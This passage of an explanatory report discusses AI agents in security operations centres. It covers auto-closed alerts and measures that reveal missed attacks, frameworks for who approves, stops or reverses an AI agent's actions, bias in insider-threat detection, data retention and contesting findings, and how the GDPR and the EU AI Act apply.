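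But auto-closure can make the gap harder to see, because an alert that the AI has closed as "benign" looks settled, unlike one in a backlog, which is plainly unreviewed. Some SOCs blurred the distinction between unreviewed and settled alerts long before language models. Pietraszek used six months of data from an IBM service that monitored 20 customers, and had to treat every alert that analysts hadn't linked to an incident as a false positive. He acknowledged that this could undercount real attacks.

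An AI's misses may also be more consistent than those of an overloaded team. Tired analysts skip different alerts on different days, but an AI may wrongly close alerts about the same kind of attack every time. An intruder who discovers this can rely on it, even if the AI misses fewer attacks overall.

### Measures that would reveal a failing loop

Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which no analyst makes a decision. A SOC with auto-closure should split this rate into alerts that the AI closed and alerts that neither an analyst nor the AI examined. Otherwise, the problem of uninvestigated alerts will appear to vanish as soon as the SOC introduces the AI.

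The following measures would have a better chance of showing that the loop is failing:

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Planted attacks that reach an analyst, by technique | The AI closes a technique that it used to flag |
| Estimated misses among closed alerts, with a range | The estimate rises, or the range widens because of fewer reviews |
| Confirmed incidents with an earlier auto-closed alert | Several involve the same category of alert |
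| Share of alerts auto-closed, by category | A sudden rise with no known change on the network |
| Categories with no recent human verdict | The list grows |
| Closed alerts that keep returning | The same machine triggers them for more than a week |

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. *SherAgent* (2026) suggests that alerts that recur for more than seven days may come from an intrusion that investigators misjudged or failed to contain. But a backup program can cause the same pattern in an ordinary SOC, so recurring alerts are a reason to check the machine.

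Managers should read the measures together. If precision and the share of auto-closed alerts both rise, the AI has probably improved if it still passes planted attacks to analysts, but if it has started closing them, it is probably suppressing real attacks too. A fall in the number of misses that auditors find is a good sign only if they reviewed as many alerts as before and chose them in the same way.

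*SENTINEL-RL* proposes automatic recall reports every quarter and a minimum recall that each update must meet. Quarterly reports may be too slow, given how quickly CrowdStrike's closures became less reliable. A SOC could run a few planted attacks every day and use the quarterly report for estimates that need more data. It should also decide in advance how it will respond to a warning sign. In REFINE, for example, a missed threat restarts the rewriting of the AI's instructions. For auto-closure, a reasonable first step is to send the affected category back to analysts and recheck the alerts that the AI has closed since the last successful test.

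## Who may approve, stop and reverse an action

An AI that wrongly closes an alert leaves an intruder undisturbed. If the SOC also lets the AI respond to attacks, a mistake can harm people directly, for example by locking an employee out of their account. The SOC must therefore decide who authorises each kind of action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can stop or reverse the action. Under full autonomy, the AI acts alone and people at most check its record later.

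How much authority an agent should have depends on more than its skill. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do. That permission depends on how much the organisation is willing to answer for. At the lowest of the paper's five levels of permission, an agent performs a limited task only when a person asks. At the third, it can carry out a series of steps, but each action needs human approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard.

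A single agent can also have different permissions for different actions. The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* may search logs freely. It may take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second AI agent has checked its reasoning. For a third group of commands, it must wait for an analyst to click a button.

### The "symbiotic" framework

Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues (2025), in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, divide a SOC's work into 29 functions and propose four kinds of AI agent to share it. They use "symbiotic" to mean that analysts and agents work as partners who depend on each other. Thirteen of the functions concern seeing what is happening, from choosing data sources to ranking alerts, 11 concern planning and carrying out a response, and five concern learning from incidents.

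They classified each function by the thought, attention and coordination it requires. Very few were easy to automate, meaning quick, undemanding and possible for one person to do alone. Carrying out a technical response was one of these, but choosing the response took slow, careful thinking by several people. This suggests that when an account is stolen, people could decide whether to disable it and software could carry out the decision.

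The four agent roles come with levels of autonomy (the examples are invented):

| Role | Level | What the agent does | Example for a suspicious login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1–2 | Informs and recommends, but never acts alone | Summarises the account's recent logins |
| Auto-Pilot | 2–3 | Carries out scripted actions in stable conditions | Demands an extra login check |
| Companion | 3–4 | Works through difficult cases with an analyst | Discusses whether a business trip explains the login |
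| Operator | 4 and above | Decides and acts within set limits | Disables the account |

The levels overlap, so a SOC can't determine from the level alone who authorises an action. A Level 3 agent could be an Auto-Pilot following a script or a Companion weighing evidence with an analyst.

Yaich and colleagues also add a thirtieth function, Agent Collaboration and Oversight. Tier 1 analysts would approve or reject the agents' proposals, tier 2 would adjust the response as the agents' assessments changed, and tier 3 would design the system of agents and set its limits. Listing oversight as a separate function lets a manager assign staff and time to it. In this framework, agents would also show their beliefs, goals and intentions, so an analyst could dispute a specific belief, such as "nobody in finance is travelling this week".

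The list of functions draws on current practice in several industries and on expert review. But nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and Yaich and colleagues leave it to future research to build the agents and try them in a working SOC.

### Autonomy that grows with trust

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, use five levels. At Level 0 analysts do everything by hand, and at Level 4 agents handle whole incidents while people mostly audit them. Unlike Yaich and colleagues, they give a formula for how much autonomy an AI should have:

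*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *A* is autonomy, *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk and *T* is analysts' trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is 1 − *A*. Trust rises with clear explanations, good past performance and low uncertainty.

Suppose the task is disabling accounts, with a complexity of 0.4, a risk of 0.8 and both weights at 0.5. The first bracket then equals 0.6, and the result depends on trust:

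- Trust of 0.3: *A* = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. This is Level 2, where an analyst approves critical actions.
- Trust of 0.9: *A* = 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94. This is Level 4, with minimal oversight.

Wrongly disabling an account does as much harm in the second case as in the first. With complete trust, the formula allows full autonomy for any task, however risky. Trust is also a doubtful basis for autonomy when persuasive explanations can raise it without making the AI more accurate. A SOC using such a formula should cap autonomy for the most harmful actions, whatever the level of trust.

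The paper's examples are more cautious than its formula. At Level 1, locking an account requires approval from a tier 2 analyst, and even at Level 3 the agents respond on their own only to low-risk incidents. Yaich and colleagues would let tier 1 analysts approve containment, which matters at night if only junior staff are on duty.

Mohsin and colleagues tried an AI assistant called CyberAlly in exercises where one team attacked a simulated port and another defended it. They report that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes and that false positives fell from 70% to 35%. These results are promising, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the assistant's effect from that of the defenders' practice. Analysts also had to reverse some unintended blocks, but Mohsin and colleagues don't report how many.

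Both frameworks can help a SOC write down who decides what, but neither paper shows that a real SOC using its levels would stop more attacks or lock out fewer innocent people.

### One account at night

Suppose that at 02:10 an agent detects a finance manager's account logging in from an unfamiliar country and starting to download supplier contracts. The agent estimates an 80% chance that an intruder has stolen the account, and proposes disabling it. But the manager may be travelling and need to approve an urgent payment by 06:00.

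| | Prior approval | Supervised action with a veto | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent disables the account | When an analyst approves, perhaps at 02:30 | At 02:15, unless an analyst objects | At 02:10 |
| If no analyst responds | The account stays active | The agent disables it | The agent disables it |
| Harm if the login is genuine | Little, if the analyst checks first | A lockout, unless the analyst objects in time | A lockout until somebody notices |
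| Who can reverse it | The analyst who approved it | The supervising analyst | Whoever takes the manager's call |
| Who answers for a mistake | The analyst, and whoever set the workload | Whoever set the delay, and the analyst if a veto was realistic | Whoever gave the agent this permission |

Approval and a veto differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds. If the only analyst on duty is busy with another incident, a system that needs prior approval leaves the intruder in the account, while a system subject only to a veto acts with full autonomy after a five-minute delay.

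A SOC should judge reversibility by the consequences of acting and of delaying, as well as by whether the software can undo the action. Re-enabling an account may take a minute, but that doesn't undo a payment missed while the account was disabled. If the SOC delays, an intruder may copy contracts that the company can't recall.

Acting at once makes sense when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected harm of a wrongful lockout. If an analyst would eventually reach the right decision, the condition is:

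*p* × loss from waiting > (1 − *p*) × harm of a wrongful lockout

At *p* = 80%, the loss from waiting needs to exceed only a quarter of the harm of a lockout. At *p* = 1%, roughly the precision of the detector with 95% recall in the earlier example, the loss would need to exceed 99 times that harm.

In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of the security company Palo Alto Networks recommends smaller actions while analysts investigate, such as reducing a user's privileges or requiring an extra login check. His company sells products that do this, but the advice is sound, because a genuine manager could pass the check and approve the payment, while an intruder with only the password would fail it.

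Some products already act without prior approval. One Microsoft feature suspends compromised accounts and isolates devices when it detects with high confidence that an attacker is using them. The isolation is time-limited, and staff can end it early after investigating. They can also re-enable a suspended account, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Someone must still be available to make these reversals.

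Responsibility should fall on the people who have the power to decide. An analyst who had 30 seconds and a one-line summary shouldn't take all the blame for approving a bad proposal, because somebody else chose those conditions. An AI agent with full autonomy can't be held responsible for its mistakes, so the SOC needs to name the person who allowed it to disable accounts. That person should know about every wrongful lockout.

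### A simulation in which review reduces detection

What happens to unreviewed alerts also explains why full review lowered detection in the September 2026 simulation from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. Its three layers of AI-assisted detection flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a randomly chosen share *r* of the flagged alerts. They confirm 90% of the real attacks they see, and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless alerts. The system acts on every alert they don't review:

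detection = 0.984 × (0.90*r* + 1 − *r*)

false alarms = 0.143 × (0.05*r* + 1 − *r*)

| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review cancels 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the correct detections. Analysts can't add detections because they see only what the system flags.

Reviewing every alert may still be worthwhile. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, or 200 in 10,000. Over that many events, reviewing every alert instead of 12% of them would prevent about 1,170 wrongful actions but miss 17 more attacks. This would reduce total harm if a missed attack does less harm than about 68 wrongful actions.

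In these two formulas, both detection and false alarms change at a constant rate as *r* rises. If each missed attack, wrongful action and review adds a fixed loss, the total loss is lowest when reviewing either everything or as little as possible. The formulas therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between the extremes.

Changing what happens to unreviewed alerts reverses the result. Under prior approval, the system takes no action until an analyst agrees, so detection is 0.984 × 0.90*r*. Reviewing 12% of alerts would then stop only about 11% of attacks, compared with 88.5% under full review. The paper also states that its result depends on reliable automatic action. By its formula, if automatic action stopped fewer than 90% of the attacks it was used on, more review would again improve detection.

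The simulation also assumes that analysts are equally accurate no matter how many alerts they review, and it includes no data from a real SOC. It gives a good reason to decide what happens when no analyst is free, but it is weak evidence for reducing human review in general.

### Whether human approval is too slow

The first argument against requiring prior approval is the speed of attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. AFCEA's *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize-winning essay by the journalist David Geer, puts the wait for human approval at 20 minutes. If detection takes another ten minutes, the average intruder will have reached a second system before the SOC acts, and no realistic approval process would be quick enough to stop the fastest.

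Automation lets attackers launch many attacks with little effort, while every approval takes an analyst's time. The approval queue will therefore be longest when delays do the most harm. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 AI systems built for attack with 35 built for defence. The attack systems mostly ran without human approval, while most of the defensive ones still required it.

The strongest version of the argument is Geer's proposal that people keep their authority but exercise it in advance, for example by telling an agent to keep core services running and instantly isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement through the network. Managers could settle such a policy during the day, after consulting the departments it affects. Their decision may well be better than that of a tired analyst at 3 a.m., especially one who tends to follow the AI's advice anyway.

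Microsoft describes a real attack in which its software identified and contained an account the attackers were using. About half an hour after the attack began, the attackers tried to use that account to encrypt other devices remotely, but the devices running Microsoft's protection were safe. This is one success reported by the seller, and a 20-minute approval might also have been fast enough if the software had identified the account within ten minutes of the start. But the example shows how automatic action can prevent serious damage.

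Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes the premise that AI has made attacks fast. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, on his site MalwareTech (2026), he points out that the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds in 2003. He argues that preventive defences can stop even the fastest attacks without AI. Prevention seems the best answer to a 27-second intrusion, since an agent that has to search several logs may also be too late. But a SOC still has to decide what to do about an intruder who has already got in.

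A stronger reply is that automation also speeds up mistakes. An agent that disabled every account flagged in the earlier example would lock out about 105 innocent users for each intruder. Analysts who can stop one bad action may not notice that many in time. An attacker who learned what triggers a lockout could also cause one, perhaps to keep the SOC's own staff out during an attack.

Advocates of faster action also accept limits. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* says automatic actions should be narrow, reversible and explainable, and should take into account what the affected machine does. Joe Slowik of Dataminr told a conference that human-in-the-loop processes can't keep up with attackers, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that he still expects people to make decisions with AI's help. In *AgentSOC* (2026), the language model responded in 480 milliseconds on average, but the design still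 sends high-risk actions to a person.

Official advice is more cautious still. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). In a passage quoted by AutoKaam, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. Ndichu and colleagues likewise conclude from their research survey that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

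The speed argument therefore justifies some automatic action, but not general autonomy. It is strongest when an attack is spreading quickly, the evidence is good and the response is narrow and easy to undo. An extra login check at 02:10 is narrower and easier to undo than disabling the account. Shutting down a hospital's main database is neither narrow nor easy to undo, so a person should approve it, and the SOC should make sure somebody can do so within minutes.

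### Authority over changes to the loop

A decision about one account affects much less than a decision about how the agent will treat all later accounts. Suppose the finance manager was travelling, and the analyst restores the account. The correction affects only that account unless somebody also instructs the agent to ignore unfamiliar countries for finance staff. That instruction would prevent similar lockouts, but it would also help an intruder who logs in to a stolen finance account from abroad.

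Permission to approve an action shouldn't automatically include permission to change the feedback loop. The most autonomous level that Mohsin and colleagues describe doesn't clearly separate the two, because its example agent both contains attacks and continuously updates its own detection models. A SOC could reasonably allow the containment while requiring a person to approve every update. The need for speed is a weak objection, since a new threshold or instruction can usually wait until the morning.

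Existing products give some people considerable power over the feedback loop. Microsoft lets several kinds of administrator configure its automatic response, including User Administrators, who ordinarily manage accounts. Microsoft says staff can also exclude named users from automatic containment. An exclusion could spare a chief executive an embarrassing lockout, but it also makes the account more valuable to attackers.

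Each kind of change needs a check suited to the harm it could do:

| Change | Harm if it is wrong | Check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the confidence needed to disable an account | Many wrongful lockouts | Count the accounts it would have disabled last month |
| Exclude an account from automatic containment | An intruder can use the account freely | Require an owner, an expiry date and another safeguard |
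| Rewrite the agent's instructions | The agent dismisses a whole kind of attack | Replay verified attacks and read every changed line |
| Allow a new kind of action | Damage that staff can't quickly undo | Rehearse the reversal and time it |

One person should propose the change and another should approve it. The agent may draft a proposal, but it shouldn't approve its own. The approver needs to be independent enough to refuse, so a junior analyst shouldn't be the only check on a manager who wants fewer alerts.

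Emergencies need a faster approval process. An engineer might have to exclude a program at night because a faulty update is locking out hundreds of people. The SOC could let one person make that change for 24 hours, after which it lapses unless a second person approves it.

Stopping the agent should be easier than expanding its powers. Any analyst on duty should be able to suspend its permission to act, and a senior person should review the cause before restoring it. The SOC also needs a plan for covering the agent's work while it is suspended, or analysts will hesitate to stop it because they can't handle the queue themselves.

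### What analysts want

Analysts may not welcome the shared arrangements that these frameworks recommend. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of responding to an incident. They preferred either entirely human or fully automated work, with little desire for anything in between. The paper recommends introducing automation gradually so that analysts will accept it.

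The survey measured preferences, so it can't show which arrangement catches more attacks. The analysts' preferences may still be reasonable, because sharing a decision with the AI can leave them responsible for a choice it has largely made. They control the decision when the work is fully human and don't have to supervise it when the work is fully automated.

Yaich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies from other fields, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was clearest for decisions, while creative tasks showed modest gains. Shared work may still work well in a SOC, especially when analysts know local facts that the AI lacks, but the SOC should test it against analysts alone and AI alone.

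A clear division of tasks may suit analysts better than joint responsibility for every alert. The SOC could fully automate extra login checks, let people decide when to shut down important servers, and require an analyst's prior approval only for the few actions that benefit from both the AI's speed and the analyst's knowledge. Analysts would then also have more time for each approval.

### What a reviewer needs

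An approval button gives a reviewer real authority only if they have enough time to check each proposal. If an agent makes 40 proposals an hour, one reviewer has 90 seconds for each. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict took about 2.8 minutes to check a malicious email, so 40 such checks would take nearly two hours. The SOC would have to add reviewers, reduce the number of proposals or admit that it isn't really reviewing them.

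Reviewers also need evidence that they can check for themselves. Geer suggests a one-sentence summary that gives the reason for an action and the AI's confidence, so that a commander can verify it at a glance. A reviewer could understand the agent's claim from that summary but could not tell whether it is true. For the finance manager's account, a reviewer would need the login records, the manager's travel plans and a list of any searches that failed.

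*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model, in which the agent works like an apprentice. The agent suggests how to proceed and provides evidence, and the analyst judges whether the suggestion holds up. The agent also learns from the analyst's objections, so those lessons would need the same approval as any other change to the feedback loop.

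Competence includes knowledge of the organisation as well as of attacks. In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers. The experts wanted people to remain responsible for taking the organisation's circumstances into account in final decisions. A night-shift analyst at an outside provider may recognise a stolen account but not know that a payment is due at 06:00. The provider needs a customer contact who will answer the phone so that the analyst can weigh the harm of a lockout.

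Analysts also need real power to refuse the AI's proposals. They will probably accept too many if they need a manager's permission to reject a proposal but not to accept it, or if their bonuses depend on response times. A refusal rate near zero may mean that the AI is excellent, but it may also mean that reviewers have stopped trying.

Finally, reviewers need a log that they can use during an incident as well as after it, so that whoever answers the finance manager's call can quickly find out why the account is locked. The log in *SENTINEL-RL* links the agent's reasoning, cited evidence, confidence and policy version to the human sign-off, and protects the record against later changes. A SOC should add what the reviewer saw, how long they spent, and whether anyone later reversed the action.

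A SOC can test all five conditions by occasionally giving reviewers a proposal it knows is wrong, such as disabling a harmless test account. If they approve it, the log should help show whether they lacked time, evidence or knowledge, and talking with them may reveal whether they felt free to refuse. The SOC can then have them reverse the action and measure how long it takes.

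## What is owed to the people who are monitored

The suspicion behind a wrongful lockout can last long after somebody restores the account, because the SOC keeps a record of the alert and may train its detectors on it. Such records affect the employees and other users whose behaviour the detectors analyse. Analysts are affected too, because the software logs their corrections.

### How behaviour-based detection works

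Behaviour-based detection looks for departures from habit, because an intruder with a stolen password logs in correctly and a dishonest employee opens files they are allowed to open. The software, often called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), builds a profile of what each person or machine normally does and scores new activity by how unusual it is. It may also compare people with colleagues in similar jobs. According to the literature review *Toward an Insider Threat Education Platform* (2024), these tools search logs using machine learning, with and without labelled examples.

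The profile needs a lot of personal data, such as the person's name, login times and places, files opened, websites visited, job title and holiday dates. Banstola and colleagues ran the Companion, which traces devices to their owners, on local machines so that the names of students and staff never left the network.

Some researchers would collect more data about employees. In *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) list resentment and financial hardship among the signs of a malicious insider, and recommend tuning detectors to psychological as well as behavioural indicators. They also want monitoring to be proportionate, and warn that excessive alerts can hide the real warning signs. These aims conflict, because a detector can't look for financial hardship without data about people's finances, and most people who are short of money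 steal nothing. The review also reports that most insider threats are unintentional, and that 80% of those incidents come from human error. Training people or blocking an upload may prevent many of them without profiling anyone.

*Facade* (2024) describes Google's insider-threat detector, which records only potentially sensitive actions on company systems. The detector excludes personal accounts, general browsing and private meetings, and takes its background information from sources that any colleague can see.

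### How feedback can entrench unequal suspicion

Suppose a company has 9,000 day staff and 1,000 night staff, and 2% of each group break the rules on handling customer data. The detector was trained mostly on day staff activity, so it flags night work as unusual. For simplicity, assume that flags depend only on working hours and that an investigation always finds a breach if there is one.

| | Day staff | Night staff |
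|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People who broke the rules | 180 | 20 |
| Flagged and investigated | 450 (5%) | 400 (40%) |
| Confirmed breaches | 9 | 8 |
| Confirmed per 1,000 employees | 1 | 8 |
| Confirmed per 100 investigations | 2 | 2 |

Night staff make up 10% of the workforce but 47% of the confirmed cases. If the SOC retrains the detector on these cases and counts everyone it didn't investigate as innocent, the detector will rate night staff as eight times as risky as other staff. This is the same selective-labels problem that arises with alerts, but here the labels apply to people.

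The outcome depends on how the SOC uses the new scores. Suppose it can carry out 850 investigations a year. If it divides them in proportion to past confirmed cases, night staff will get 400 again, and the disparity will persist. If it starts with the riskiest group, all 850 will go to night staff and confirm 17 breaches, the same total as before, so a manager would see no loss of performance. But every breach on record would now be by night staff, while 180 day staff would have broken the rules unnoticed.

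The last row of the table shows that investigations find breaches equally often in both groups, so the extra flags on night staff have no basis in their conduct. This comparison needs many cases, because with only nine and eight confirmed breaches, the true rate among night staff could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6 times the rate among day staff. It also fails if investigators search night workers' accounts more thoroughly and so find more minor breaches.

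Google checks that the detector's final results do not over-represent certain categories of employees. That check would catch this example if shift were one of the categories. A company that checked only sex and ethnicity might miss it, though night staff often differ from day staff in those respects too.

Comparing night workers with each other would remove many of the unfair flags. But an intruder using a night worker's account at 02:00 would also look more normal, so the detector would need other clues, such as an unfamiliar device. Investigating people at random would measure the true rates, but would require searching the accounts of people nobody suspects. A less intrusive option is to review a random sample of events with the names hidden, and reveal a name only when the evidence points to a breach.

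### What to collect and how long to keep it

Even an accurate and even-handed detector may collect too much. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and European human-rights law ask similar questions about monitoring. For a plan to catch staff copying customer files, they would be:

- Necessity: would something less intrusive work? If the company can block copying to personal drives, it may not need to log every file that people open.
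- Proportionality: is the benefit worth the intrusion? Recording everyone's screen to catch one leak in ten years probably isn't.
- Data minimisation: does each item help? A file's name and size may be enough without its contents.
- Retention: when does the company stop needing the data?

Retraining creates pressure to keep every record. Engineers want old examples so that a new model still handles them correctly, auditors want closed alerts to review, and investigators want old logs because breaches come to light late. Deleting all records after 90 days would therefore often destroy the alerts that most need relabelling. But almost any record might help retraining, so accepting that as a reason to keep records would remove the limit on retention.

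Stored records can also leak. Gelman and colleagues report that managers at H&M in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems. Staff learned the extent of the notes when a network drive accidentally exposed them, and a German regulator fined the company €35.3 million.

A SOC can reduce the conflict by separating records according to their use. The periods below are examples, and the right ones depend on the organisation and on national law:

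| Record | What identifies the person | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activity logs | Name, with restricted access | 90 days |
| Closed alerts, for audits and late discoveries | A code, with the key held outside the SOC | 12 months |
| Sample of harmless activity, for retraining | Job type and rough time of day | 6 months |
| Verified attacks, for the test set | Nothing about the victim | While the technique matters |

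Replacing names with codes doesn't make data anonymous. If only one payroll clerk works on Sunday nights, the job and time identify that person, and the GDPR still applies. The 90-day limit on keeping logs weakens security because the SOC can't run a corrected rule on logs it has deleted. It could keep logs longer for a few critical systems and explain why.

Engineers can use the trusted test set to check whether a detector needs the full data. They can train one detector on the full data and another on the reduced data, then compare how many verified attacks each catches. If the results are the same, the SOC has little reason to keep the full data for training.

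### Contesting a finding

Suppose an accountant on the night shift downloads 400 customer files at 02:00. The detector flags it, and a hurried analyst records a confirmed data theft. In fact, the accountant's manager had asked for the files for an audit. A fair route for putting this right could have six steps:

1. Preserve: the SOC saves the relevant logs so that nobody can alter them and routine deletion doesn't remove them.
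2. Notify: the company tells the accountant about the finding before it decides on any discipline.
3. Disclose: the accountant sees which activity caused suspicion, when it happened and what evidence supports the finding.
4. Answer: the accountant replies, with a colleague or union representative if they wish, and can name witnesses.
5. Review: somebody who had no part in the original finding judges the evidence before seeing the AI's score.
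6. Repair: the company restores access, corrects the personnel file and informs everyone it had told about the accusation.

Employers can reasonably object that early notice would help a guilty person destroy evidence or warn an accomplice. This justifies a delay while investigators secure the logs, but the delay should have an end date, and somebody outside the SOC should approve any extension. The company can also withhold a detector's exact threshold, since the accountant needs to know what they supposedly did, not how to avoid detection.

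After the accountant is cleared, the SOC still has to correct the detector. It has to change the label from "confirmed theft" to "benign trigger" in every copy of the training data, and add the reason and its scope. Teaching the detector to ignore this accountant would be dangerous because it would protect anyone who stole the account, and teaching it to ignore night-time downloads would be worse. A safer correction covers only exports for this audit, from this system, by people the manager has named, and expires when the audit ends.

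An engineer should then look for other people the SOC accused on the same grounds, and retrain or roll back any model that learned from the wrong label. The detector also shouldn't count past investigations as a sign of risk. Otherwise, the mistaken accusation would raise the accountant's score even after the company had withdrawn it.

When a review ends without a clear answer, the SOC should mark the case "undetermined" and leave it out of training, since the evidence supports neither "theft" nor "harmless" as a label. It also shouldn't treat the number of successful challenges as the detector's error rate. People can challenge only the findings they know about, and some will stay silent because they fear for their jobs.

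### When correction logs become performance records

A correction log shows who disagreed with the AI, how often and how quickly. Managers may want to use it to rate analysts, but this can damage the feedback, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose an analyst gains credit when a reviewer upholds an objection and loses credit when the reviewer rejects it. Let *p* be the probability that the objection is right. Objecting improves the analyst's rating only if:

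*p* × credit > (1 − *p*) × penalty

If credit and penalty are equal, an analyst protecting their rating should object only when *p* is above 50%. But if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless investigation, the SOC should escalate whenever *p* is above about 9%, as in the earlier example. So when an analyst sees a 30% chance of an attack, objecting is best for the SOC but is likely to lower the analyst's rating.

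Making the penalty a tenth of the credit would align the two thresholds in theory, but analysts would still be safer staying silent, because hardly anyone finds out when they wrongly agree that an alert is harmless. Most objections to cleared emails in Bono's phishing trial were wrong, so an analyst rated on the share of objections that reviewers uphold could raise that share by objecting only in obvious cases. The SOC would then miss the less obvious threats that other objections would have caught. It is unclear how strongly real analysts respond to such incentives, but the incentives clearly discourage useful objections.

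Timing data can also mislead. At the university SOC, one analyst's median time to close a ticket with the Companion was 141.6 minutes, compared with under ten for two colleagues. Banstola and colleagues explain that the clock kept running through interruptions and handovers, and that this analyst had closed only four such tickets. A manager who saw only the ranking would think the analyst was very slow.

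Data collected for one purpose is easily used for another. Gelman and colleagues describe how software at the bank Barclays first gave managers anonymous figures on how long employees spent at their desks and later tracked individuals. Amazon turned data from handheld scanners in its French warehouses into a measure of workers' speed, and the French privacy regulator fined the company in 2023.

A permanent SOC probably can't keep its logs from managers entirely, as the university study did, because it must be able to investigate an analyst who closes alerts about their own misconduct, and to help one who keeps missing attacks. It could set narrower limits:

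- Engineers who maintain the detectors see corrections under codes instead of names.
- Managers see totals for each rule or type of alert, and only for groups large enough to hide individuals.
- Opening a named record requires a specific serious incident and approval from two people, one of them outside the analyst's chain of command.
- The software logs every such access, and the analyst learns of it once the inquiry allows.
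- The SOC deletes the link to the name when it has finished checking the correction.

Reporting only totals does little to hide individuals in a small team. Three analysts handled nearly all the tickets in the university study, so colleagues could probably guess who was who. It would be better if managers of such teams saw no breakdown.

The SOC could still assess competence through announced exercises with known answers, which test skill without penalizing everyday disagreement. It could also privately show each analyst their correction history so they can learn from it.

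### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to almost everything a SOC does with data about identifiable people, with or without AI. Employers usually rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis. Recital 49 recognises network security as such an interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Consent rarely works as a basis because employees can't freely refuse their employer. Staff have a right to know about the monitoring, to obtain their data and to have errors corrected. Systematic monitoring usually also requires a written assessment of the risks to staff. Article 88 lets member states add their own workplace rules, so the details differ by country.

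Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the decision. The article covers automatic dismissal but not an extra login check, and a lockout that costs somebody a shift's pay is harder to classify. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a SOC should check the text in force.

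A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an analyst approves it. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. A security provider might likewise be making automated decisions if its clients nearly always suspend the employees it scores as risky. The case concerned lending, so applying it to security is an inference rather than settled law.

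Two other decisions bear more directly on security monitoring:

- In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an employee whose employer read his messages and dismissed him. The courts there had mentioned possible damage to the company's computer systems, but nothing suggested that he had actually created such a risk. A general appeal to security was not enough.
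- In 2025, Italy's privacy regulator fined the regional government of Lombardy €50,000 over staff records that included email metadata kept for 90 days and web-browsing logs kept for 12 months. SOCs use the same kinds of record every day, so they can't assume that a security purpose justifies keeping them for a year.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their intended use. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses most relevant here, including worker monitoring and critical infrastructure.

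The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply to most SOC detectors. The Act treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of these excluded components, such as those that detect unauthorised access and suspicious email addresses. An agent that can shut down computers controlling a power station is a less certain case. The July amendment, which came after the draft, counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

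AI that monitors or evaluates workers is high-risk under a separate heading. The draft guidelines include "employee risk profiling", meaning the assessment of whether someone is likely to break workplace rules, but exclude systems used purely to protect property and company assets. An insider-threat detector both profiles employees and protects assets, so the sensible reading is that its classification depends on how the company uses it. A score that only prompts the SOC to check for stolen files probably falls outside the heading, while one that is also added to a personnel file or informs a dismissal falls within it.

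According to the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The company also can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks, because that exemption never covers profiling. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gives monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring as an example. However, the guidelines are not binding and will remain non-binding after the Commission adopts a final version (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

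For systems that are high-risk, the Act's duties include these:

- Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26): the people in charge must have the competence and authority to override or stop the system, and the design must help them stay alert to automation bias.
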